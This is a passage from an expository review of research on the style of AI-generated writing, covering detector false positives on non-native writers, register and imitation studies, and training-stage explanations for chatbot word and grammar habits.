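The classifier catches almost every machine-made text, but only 96 of the 184 texts it flags (about 52%) are machine-made, and people wrote the rest. The share of correct flags would be about 91% if 500 of the 1,000 texts were machine-made, and about 9% if only 10 were.

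The real result could be worse, since error rates can rise on unfamiliar writing. It could also be better if the school chose a detector with a lower false-positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of human texts instead of 9.8%, and still caught 96 of the 100 machine texts, about 91% of the texts it flagged would be machine-generated.

Some commercial detectors have low false-positive rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT, and both rarely labeled an essay "AI." They made more mistakes when the label "mixed" also counted as a detection. For GPTZero, counting that label and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

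The risk also grows with the number of essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its mistakes are independent, an applicant who submits four essays has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag.

Other detectors are much less accurate. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas of four detectors, in which freely available systems labeled up to 78% of human text as machine-made. When the auditors capped false positives at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect machine text.

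### False accusations of non-native writers

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum. The essays were written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of them as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a school that acted on any single flag would have wrongly accused nearly all of their writers.

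This is probably because many detectors flag text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a language model can easily predict. Someone writing in a second language may rely on common words and familiar phrases, which are easy to predict. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The comparison with eighth graders is imperfect, though, because the two groups also differed in age and wrote for different tests.

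These rates are for detectors from early 2023, not current ones. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells AI detection to schools, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has a commercial interest in that result, but short texts give any detector less evidence.

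Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an English editing service. About 105,000 of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, so they treated every flag on those as a false positive. They also tested the versions that native-speaking editors had revised. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
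|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The edited versions had the same authors and nearly the same content, so the detectors were responding to changes in wording. Editing made MAGE less likely to flag a document but Fast-DetectGPT more likely to do so. Non-native writers therefore can't assume that better English will protect them from a false accusation.

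The rates need careful interpretation because Park and colleagues converted each detector's score to a common scale and used the same cutoff for all 13. A rate of 100% may mean that the cutoff was wrong for that detector. A rate of 0% is also hard to judge without machine texts, since a detector that never flags anything would achieve it. The study had no comparable documents by native speakers, so we can't tell from it whether the gap from 2023 remains. It also left out commercial detectors, which schools are more likely to buy.

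*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that other audits have repeatedly found more false positives for non-native writers. It argues that this bias is hard to remove because detectors depend largely on how typical a text's language is. If so, training a detector to ignore how typical the language is would also remove much of the evidence it uses to recognize machine-generated text.

Groups other than non-native writers may also have their writing mistaken for AI text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors make this mistake with autistic people's writing. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, includes writing by English learners and students with disabilities, and texts in African American and Singaporean English.

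## How far do genre, language and instructions change the style?

Tony Berber Sardinha's 2024 study compared GPT-3.5 with human writers in four genres. Keeping genres separate matters because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an average. On Biber's first dimension, for example, telephone conversations score high and official documents score low. If a model's texts all scored somewhere in between, its telephone conversations would sound far too formal and its official documents not formal enough.

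### Differences that reverse

Berber Sardinha (2025), in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "register metamorphosis" for text that looks like one register but has the grammar of another. Conversations written by chatbots, for example, have questions and answers but tend to resemble interviews or lists of frequently asked questions. Vague prompts may explain part of this. Nieth and colleagues point out that the 2024 study used one generic prompt for each genre, which gave the model little context. A person told only to write a conversation might also produce a tidy exchange of questions and answers.

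Studies differ on whether machine text is more or less abstract than human text. Berber Sardinha reports that AI-written model texts for learners of English were more abstract than those in published textbooks and exam materials. *Locating the Intersection of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Human English Writing Skills* (2024) found the reverse for academic introductions, where Saudi writers' texts were abstract and ChatGPT's were not, though both studies found the machine texts more informational. Passives may explain the difference, since frequent passives raise a text's score for abstractness. Textbook writers probably avoid them because they write for learners, while academic introductions usually contain many, so the same rate of passives could be high compared with textbooks and low compared with introductions. "Abstract" may also mean different things in the two studies, because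 Berber Sardinha's method derives its dimensions from the texts under study.

### A benchmark in English and Czech

Milička and colleagues at Charles University in Prague built the broadest benchmark for testing genre and language together. For English they used BE21, a corpus of contemporary British writing that ranges from press reports to romance fiction. For Czech they used written texts from Koditex, a similarly varied corpus, excluding translations and poetry. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of each text and compared the models' continuations with the rest of the human text. The models range from davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to Claude Sonnet 4, so none is current. BE21 may have been in some models' training data, but the researchers found no continuation that reproduced the original.

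They score each model on each dimension as follows:

b = average difference between the human and machine continuations ÷ standard error of the change between the two halves of the human texts

These scores, which allow for the drift in style within human texts, then combine into one overall figure:

B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_k²)

Here k is the number of dimensions, six for English and eight for Czech. A model with scores of 3 on one dimension, −4 on another and 0 on the rest would have a B of 5. A lower B means a closer match, but only on average. If a model made news too formal and fiction too informal by the same amount, b would be 0. To catch such cases, the researchers also plot individual texts by genre.

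In English, most models made the text more informational (dimension 1), more explicit in its references (dimension 3) and less abstract (dimension 5). The shift toward explicit reference was especially consistent across models. They came closer to human style on dimension 6 and on dimension 2, where their texts were about as narrative as human ones.

The direction on dimension 3 needs checking, because Milička and colleagues' table puts situation-dependent reference at the high end, where Biber put explicit reference. Their reading is probably still right, because nominalizations raise a text's score on this dimension and tuned models use many of them. The comparison with Saudi writers also found ChatGPT more explicit.

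The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human English, deviating about as much as the human texts changed between their two halves. This result is hard to reconcile with Berber Sardinha's explanation of register metamorphosis, that models learn from web text without register labels. Llama's base version also learned from unlabeled text, so missing labels can't be the main reason tuned models do worse.

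A chatbot can exaggerate a register as well as flatten it, as the plots by genre from Milička and colleagues show. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo both as a chatbot and in a completion mode, which continues a given text. (The completion version is not a true base model, because OpenAI had given it preference training too.) Press and academic texts from the two versions scored much the same on dimensions 1 and 2. Fiction normally lies at the opposite end from informational prose, and the chatbot's fiction lay even further from it.

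### Is Czech harder for the models?

Overall scores were much worse in Czech. Higher scores are worse, and the best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, while even the worst models in English scored only slightly above that. Milička and colleagues had expected models to do worse in Czech, since English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training data and Czech less than 1%.

But the English and Czech scores are not directly comparable. A standard error is a standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose that a model shifts its texts by 3 points on some dimension, and that the change between human halves has a standard deviation of 6:

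| Number of texts | Standard error | b |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15 | 20 |

The model's style is the same in both rows, but its score doubles. Milička and colleagues don't report how many texts they used in each language. According to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Koditex contains nine million words, while corpora in BE21's family traditionally have about one million. The benchmark uses only part of Koditex, but the Czech sample could still be several times larger than the English one.

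The overall score also combines eight dimensions for Czech and six for English. If a model had the same b on every dimension, the two extra dimensions would make its B 15% higher in Czech (√8 ÷ √6 = 1.15). Neither problem affects rankings within a language, because the same standard errors and dimensions apply to every model. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the standard error would remove the effect of sample size.

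Some of the evidence that Czech is harder doesn't depend on the formula. Davinci-002 and both versions of Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable Czech, and at temperature 0 some other models repeated a sentence or paragraph indefinitely. These models probably write Czech less well than English, but we can't determine from the benchmark how much less.

Most models' Czech texts were more cohesive, more general and more concerned with the future than the human texts. They also kept more to a single theme, addressed the reader less and sounded more factual and less opinionated. The last two tendencies resemble the shortage of engagement and stance markers in GPT-4's English essays. But the two Czech dimensions that seem closest to Biber's first dimension, dynamic versus static and spontaneous versus prepared, showed no consistent shift. The move toward informational prose may therefore be weaker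 in Czech, unless opposite changes in different genres canceled out.

Evidence for other languages is limited, and much of it concerns words rather than grammar, as in Juzek's study of 34 languages and Lee's study of Korean. *The strange case of AI generated and human authored texts* compares five chatbots with human writers in English, Dutch and Spanish, but it is a preliminary study of educational texts. Results from different languages are also hard to combine. For example, Dimension 3 concerns explicit reference in English but cohesion in Czech.

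### Prompts and temperature

The fixed prompt that a chat application adds can change a model's style considerably. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text, and again with a leaked copy of ChatGPT's long prompt. In English, the long prompt shifted the style of all genres by similar amounts. It made the model's profile more similar to those of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own profile with the short prompt.

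The long prompt also moved the instruction to continue, which the researchers had to add after each text, so the wording of ChatGPT's prompt may not account for the whole effect. The test covers only one model, and the effect depended on the language. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked near the bottom in English but in the top quarter in Czech. A ranking based on one prompt may not hold for another. Terčon and Dobrovoljc cite research on other tasks in which rewording the prompt changed which models did best.

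Temperature had no systematic effect on the benchmark. Milička and colleagues ran most models at both 0 and 1, and the two versions of a model often had similar profiles. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which imitated English style very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at 0. Excluding the models that got stuck repeating themselves in Czech also removed some of the most extreme effects of temperature. The finding therefore applies to register in reasonably coherent text, and temperature may still affect how repetitive or varied the wording is.

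### Essays and encyclopedia entries

Dentella and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, writes two kinds of text as distinctly as people do. They collected 50 argumentative essays by college students and the openings of 50 Wikipedia entries, then had ChatGPT write on the same topics from two sets of prompts. In one set, they requested only "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article." In the other, they asked for 1,000 words and, for the essays, told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student.

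The researchers placed the texts on two scales based on 27 common function words, such as "not," "that" and "and." Their test statistics measure how often a randomly chosen essay and a randomly chosen encyclopedia entry fell in the order typical of human writing. A figure of 50% would mean that the scale did not separate essays from encyclopedia entries.

| Writer | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
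| People | 98% | 92–94% |
| ChatGPT, simple request | 93% | 59% |
| ChatGPT, 1,000 words and student role | 52% | 60% |

With the simple request, ChatGPT separated the two kinds of text almost as reliably as people did on the first scale, although the gap between them was smaller. With the other prompts, the separation disappeared. Dentella and colleagues describe the two sets as differing only in wording, but the second also changed the requested length and the role, and either could be responsible. On the second scale, ChatGPT hardly separated the two kinds with either set. (The paper calls the 59% statistically significant and the 60% not, though both figures come from the same number of texts, so at least one of the p-values must be wrong.)

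A grammatical analysis shows that ChatGPT's longer student essays were about as dense with information as human Wikipedia entries, so it was writing essays in an encyclopedic register. Within each genre, its texts varied about as much as people's did on the function-word scales. The main thing its writing lacked was the difference in style between essays and encyclopedia entries.

### Imitating particular writers

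A prompt can also name a writer instead of a genre. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only a name and a topic. Alsadhan then trained a neural classifier to distinguish the originals from the imitations for each pairing of model and writer. The reported accuracy was 90–97%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth were the hardest to detect. The reported accuracy for them was 90%, but the classifier's separate success rates for human and machine poems imply about 85%.

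Alsadhan also scored the texts with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. These are some of the median scores out of 100, where a high analytic score means formal, logical writing and a high tone score means cheerful writing:

| Writer and score | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman, analytic | 80 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| Obama, analytic | 81 | 66 | 62 | 80 |
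| Wordsworth, tone | 63 | 85 | 61 | 85 |
| Trump, tone | 20 | 76 | 3 | 34 |

In Alsadhan's scores, whether the imitations were more analytic or more positive than the originals depended on the writer and the model. All three models made Whitman's style more analytic, but two of them made Obama's much less so. GPT-4o's version of Trump was far more positive than the original, and Gemini's was far more negative. Alsadhan's summary nevertheless describes the imitations as consistently more analytic and more positive.

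The scores for tweets deserve little weight because the tweets averaged fewer than 20 words. Trump's and Obama's real tweets both have a median tone of 20.23, probably because LIWC gives that score to any text without emotional words. The classifier may also have used subject matter, since the models' tweets were all about economics or health care and the real ones may not have been.

Being able to tell an imitation from an original doesn't show how good the imitation is. A skilled human parodist's imitations might also be distinguishable from the originals, but Alsadhan's study didn't include any. It also didn't compare the imitations with poems the same models wrote when no poet was named, so we can't tell how much the instruction changed their style.

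Gupta and Ishihara tested whether an imitation could pass as the target's own work, which is a more demanding but more meaningful standard. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers, they gave six models three of the person's product reviews, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. A neural network trained to recognize authors then measured how far each imitation was from the real reviews. The distance averaged 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. An imitation passed if its distance was below 0.26.

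| Model | Average distance | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.458 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

The distance for GPT-5.2 Pro is the average of its results for two prompts. Gupta and Ishihara report 0.435, which doesn't match those results and would put GPT-5.2 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2.

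On average, every model except Gemini wrote reviews that were further from the target's style than a random stranger's would be. Gemini did better largely by copying. With each prompt, it reproduced about 700 sentences word for word from the reviews it was given. The researchers found only 58 exact matches when they compared each person's reviews with one another. Gemini also made small substitutions, such as replacing the brand name "Proctor-Silex" with "off-brand torture device" in an otherwise identical passage. It copied nearly as much when the prompt forbade copying.

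Detailed instructions helped very little. One of the two prompts explained which features of style to imitate, but it changed the average distance by less than 0.02 for five of the models. Grok did clearly worse with it, as its average distance rose from 0.447 to 0.532.

These results may even overstate how well models would do with ordinary writers. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and within that group most models did better with the more consistent reviewers. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

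More determined impersonators could do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which elaborate attacks using open models fooled authorship-verification systems up to 78% of the time. Training a model further on samples of a genre, or of one person's writing, can also narrow the gap between its style and the human one.

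## Why do language models write this way?

Tuned models usually depart further from human style than base models do, which makes tuning an obvious suspect. But tuning has several parts, and most developers publish little about them. There are five main candidate causes:

| Possible cause | How it would work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training texts | The model reproduces the rates of words and structures in these texts | The habit is common in the texts, and the base model already has it |
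| Instruction tuning | The model imitates the style of the example answers | The habit is common in the examples and appears after training on them |
| Raters' preferences | Training makes the kinds of answers that raters like more probable | Raters favor texts with the habit when the content is the same |
| Rewards for other qualities | The habit helps the model earn a reward for something else, such as brevity | The habit grows or shrinks when researchers change the reward |
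| Reuse of model output | A model learns from texts that earlier models wrote | The habit weakens when developers remove those texts |

More than one of these causes may contribute to the same habit.

### What the stages of training reveal

The tuned versions of Llama 3 in HAP-E differ much more from people in grammar and vocabulary than the base versions do. The original training texts alone can't explain this gap, because each tuned version began as the corresponding base version and so learned from the same texts. When Reinhart and colleagues used a simple regression on grammatical features to separate each model's texts from human ones, it was right about 75% of the time for the base models and typically 93–98% of the time for the tuned ones.

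Meta used instruction tuning, preference training and safety training. The comparison covers only the models before and after all three, so it doesn't show which part of tuning is responsible. Reinhart and colleagues say developers disclose too little for anyone to identify the exact cause.

Base models may also have learned some habits from chatbots. Milička and colleagues say no one can rule out that recent base models, including Llama's, learned partly from other models' output. They consider OpenAI's older davinci-002 a cleaner example. If the base Llamas did pick up chatbot habits this way, comparing them with their tuned versions would not reveal those habits.

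The format of the prompt can matter even more. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures how much of a user's informality a model reproduces in its replies. The base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, reproduced 41% of it when the prompt used a chatbot format, but 2% when the prompt was formatted as a transcript. The instruction-tuned version reproduced 4%. Instruction tuning therefore seems either to remove most of the informality or to add a little, depending on which of the two base results we compare against.

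The effect of preference training is clearer because the models had the same chat format before and after it. OLMo 2 7B fell from 4% to 1%, and preference training made all ten model lineages tested less likely to match an informal user.

Other studies that compare the stages disagree about whether instruction tuning or preference training matters more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a model could continue a text. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction tuning reduced it by 42% and preference training by 21%. In the 13B version, the reductions were 15% and 26%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through training. Each model's own conventions emerged during instruction tuning, and preference training then strengthened some differences between models and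 weakened others.

### Did "delve" come from the training texts?

Freeburg measured 10.6 em dashes per thousand words in GPT-4.1's output. The rate is about 1.6 in a collection of web text that resembles early training data, according to McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, an article by a student. This difference counts against the popular explanation that chatbots repeat what they read, although the article gives a version of that explanation for the em dash.

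Juzek and Ward tested this explanation for single words in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts and whose use in PubMed had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves," for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. GPT-3.5 used the 21 words far more often than they occurred in scientific abstracts, news or Wikipedia. These collections are only substitutes for OpenAI's training data, which is unpublished, but the comparison suggests that simple copying is unlikely. Hamilton and Mimno reached a similar conclusion about stock story elements by checking OLMo's actual training texts.

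Some journalists have suggested that "delve" came from raters in Africa, where the word may be more common. Juzek and Ward found no sign that it is more common there in a corpus of different varieties of English. But their test could easily have missed a difference, because the samples for most varieties contain only about a million words. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in PubMed in 2020. Even if a variety used it at three times that rate, we would expect fewer than two examples in its sample.

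Juzek and Ward also measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were when predicting each next word in human abstracts and in ChatGPT's versions of them. The base model was about equally uncertain on both. The chat model was 16% less uncertain on ChatGPT's versions, so tuning had made this kind of text easier for it to predict. But the test used whole abstracts, so the overused words may have contributed little to the result.

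### Do raters prefer these words?

If raters like answers with words such as "delve," preference training will make those words more probable. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and asked them to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. Overall, participants slightly favored the abstracts without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract, perhaps because they associated the word with chatbots.

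This experiment was a poor test because ChatGPT had to work the words into the abstracts, sometimes where they didn't fit. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, designed a better one. They first compared continuations by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B to find words that became more common with tuning. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and paired abstracts containing many of these words with abstracts containing few. They excluded any abstract with "delve" or another of the 21 words from the first study.

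The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters from the Global South. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. Its reported *p*-value is below 0.001, but that is for a difference from 0%, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If people had no preference, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 13% of the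 time.

The preference also depended on which words the abstract contained. People chose the wordier-sounding abstract 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced" and 46.6% of the time when it did. Raters may therefore have caused some of the overuse, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

### Which words rise with tuning?

Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, looked for the same kind of change in six model families. A base and a tuned model from each family continued 42,000 PubMed abstracts written before ChatGPT. The researchers took passages of equal length from the human and machine texts and calculated the share that contained each word. They then scored each word:

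score = min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

H, B and T are the shares for humans, the base model and the tuned model. Suppose that a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of base-model passages and 20% of tuned-model passages. The tuned model's share is 10 points above the human share and 8 points above the base model's. The score is the smaller difference, 8, minus the 2 points by which the base model exceeds humans, which gives 6. The score is cautious, because tuning raised the word's share by 8 points.

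The highest-scoring words included "to," "these," "furthermore," "additionally" and "crucial." Common words rank high because the score measures absolute differences, so a rare word such as "delve" scores low even if its rate rises a hundredfold. Ming and colleagues call the score a measure of preference learning, but acknowledge that it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

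They also found that tuning generally shifted vocabulary away from Germanic words and toward words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance." They suggest that the models were moving toward a language of prestige, because French was once the language of England's ruling class. A simpler explanation for part of the shift is that tuned models use more nominalizations. The endings "-tion," "-ment" and "-ity" all came into English from French or Latin, so writing "improvement" instead of "get better" also increases the share of words with those origins.

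Llama was the exception. Tuning raised the Romance share among its nouns and among its adverbs, but it also made both classes less common, so the overall Romance share fell. This fits the HAP-E finding that the larger tuned Llama used slightly fewer nouns than people did.

Tuning doesn't make every aspect of vocabulary less human. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) used the same models and found that in five of the six families, the tuned version's overall word use was closer to people's than the base version's. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were counted, the base version was closer in four families. The models always chose the most probable token, which may have made the base models look worse than they would in normal use.

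### How the goblins spread

A developer can examine its own rewards and training data, which outside researchers usually can't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of how one habit began. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy":

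1. The company trained its models to adopt this personality, whose prompt asked for playful language.
2. The reward for doing so favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problems.
3. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it.
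4. Some of the models' answers became training examples. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin." The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio between the two rates is therefore:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. That is compatible with the even spread in step 3. If the rates were 78 and 1 per 10,000 responses and both doubled to 156 and 2, the ratio would still be 78.

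The ratio alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could produce mentions of goblins by itself. The better evidence is that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality prompt.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, stopped rewarding creature words and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company instructed the model to avoid mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The evidence that the reward contributed is strong. The contribution of reused answers is less certain because OpenAI found goblins in the tuning data but did not report training the same model without them.

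### Could pressure to be brief make prose harder to read?

Many readers feel that chatbots have recently become harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, propose that training for mathematics and coding is partly to blame. Such training often uses verifiable rewards, which depend on whether an answer is correct and ignore how clearly the model explains it. If shorter wording also saves tokens, the model may learn to compress its language. These invented examples illustrate some of the features they measured:

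| Feature | Compressed version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | the route residents use | the route that residents use |
| Verb made from a noun | calendar the meeting | put the meeting in the calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | the new timetable bites on Mondays | the new timetable causes problems on Mondays |
| Stacked nouns | a bus route reliability review | a review of how reliable the bus routes are |

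They also measured dependency distance and counted rare word pairs. Earlier psychological research links these features to slower or more difficult reading, but this study did not test readers on the chatbots' texts, so it only estimates how difficult those texts are to read.

The researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models and some smaller open ones. They machine-translated the texts into Japanese and back, which largely preserves the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording. Most of the features became rarer. Word pairs changed little or not at all in text from the Llama models and the base version of OLMo 3, which suggests that translation doesn't simply make all text more ordinary. The change was larger for OLMo's instruction-tuned version and larger still for its reasoning version.

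That pattern fits the compression hypothesis, though the reasoning version also ran with a different system prompt. Newer models are not always worse, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

Clark and colleagues then tested the proposed mechanism by training a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to turn lists of facts into sentences. A correct, properly formatted sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty λ for each token. Some training runs also had a second penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If one wording is Δ tokens shorter than another and both are correct, the best strategy under these rewards is:

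new odds of the shorter wording = old odds × e^(λΔ ÷ β)

With λ = 0.1, β = 0.04 and a difference of one token, the odds rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. Even odds between "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" would become about 12 to 1.

The model used shorter wordings more often as the length penalty increased. Without the drift penalty, it left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every length penalty tested. It also began to leave out "that" in constructions that this training had not covered, such as "sure that." But of four unrelated constructions, only the possessive shifted toward the shorter form ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only without the drift penalty.

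This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse prose. It doesn't show that length penalties made the prose of companies' models dense. It didn't test stacked nouns, verbs made from nouns or inanimate subjects, and it used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on single sentences, which is very different from a commercial chatbot.

The formula also helps explain how raters' small preferences could have large effects. In the standard model of preference training, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6), or about 0.1. With the same β of 0.04, that difference would multiply the odds of the preferred text by about 11. But Juzek and Ward's participants compared whole abstracts, so the effect on any one word would be smaller.

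### Can the same causes explain grammar?

Most of the direct evidence concerns word choice. In OpenAI's account, a reward for creature metaphors explains the goblins, but that reward has no obvious connection with nominalizations or participial clauses. Juzek and Ward's raters compared abstracts that differed mainly in vocabulary.

Pressure to be brief explains some grammatical habits better than others. "Cutting waits by half" is shorter than "and this cut waits by half," so compression could favor participial clauses. But nominalizations can make a sentence longer, as in the earlier pair about the bus network. The dense style also appeared before the first wave of reasoning models, since HAP-E found it in GPT-4o and Llama 3, released in the spring of 2024. Clark and colleagues themselves note that training on human feedback has tended to reward longer answers. Their hypothesis therefore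 fits the compressed prose of recent models better than the noun-heavy style of 2024.

A bias toward formal writing could explain more of the evidence. It would lead models to favor nominalizations, Romance vocabulary and words such as "furthermore," and make them less likely to match a user's informality. The bias could come from the example answers, the raters or both. It doesn't explain why the larger tuned Llama used more contractions than people did. Researchers could test whether raters contribute to the bias by asking people to choose between two passages with the same content, one that relies mainly on verbs and one that relies mainly on nouns.

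Training on model output could spread grammatical habits as easily as vocabulary, because a model learns from whole texts, but it can't explain where a habit began. It might also explain why models from different companies share habits, if developers train on one another's output. Researchers could test whether habits spread this way by tuning two copies of the same base model, one on human answers and the other on a chatbot's answers to the same requests.

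## What happens to human writing when people use language models?

Much of what people now publish mixes human and machine writing. A scientist may draft a paper alone, then ask a chatbot to polish only the introduction. Rewriting studies show what a model changes in a human text, and before-and-after studies show how published writing has changed since people began using language models.

### Why so much text is mixed

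People use the same model very differently even for the same task. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o Mini. Of those 55, 12 refused to generate any of their essay with it and about half relied on it heavily.

Scientists also use chatbots for many small jobs. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk note that people typically use models to improve their own text, and that improved passages tend to alternate with untouched ones within a document.

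Few authors disclose their use of AI writing tools. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed using these tools, although 70% of journals had rules on their use. Disclosure seems more common in biology. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use.

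### What models change when they edit

In the essay experiment, people who relied heavily on the model used half as many pronouns as people without it, and their essays were 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other writers. Essays by people who used the model little, mainly for information or advice, resembled those written without it.

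The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral even without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though including the light users would dilute any effect.

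Abdulhai and colleagues removed this element of choice in a separate experiment on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student revised their draft after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers then had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts. The models cut pronouns by 40–60% when asked for a general revision, and only slightly less when asked for minimal edits.

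Language models could change the meaning of a text even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

The instructions may explain part of the problem, because the models usually received the expert's feedback too, which could ask for better evidence or reasoning even when the request was for grammar edits. But feedback can't explain all the changes, because the models' shifts in emotional language were even larger without it. The human baseline is also conservative, since authors may be reluctant to change their own work. A professional editor might have altered the essays more than the students did.

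Van Nuenen found changes in the same direction when three newer models rewrote personal stories. The table shows the average change after a general request to improve a story.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Word length | +9% |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

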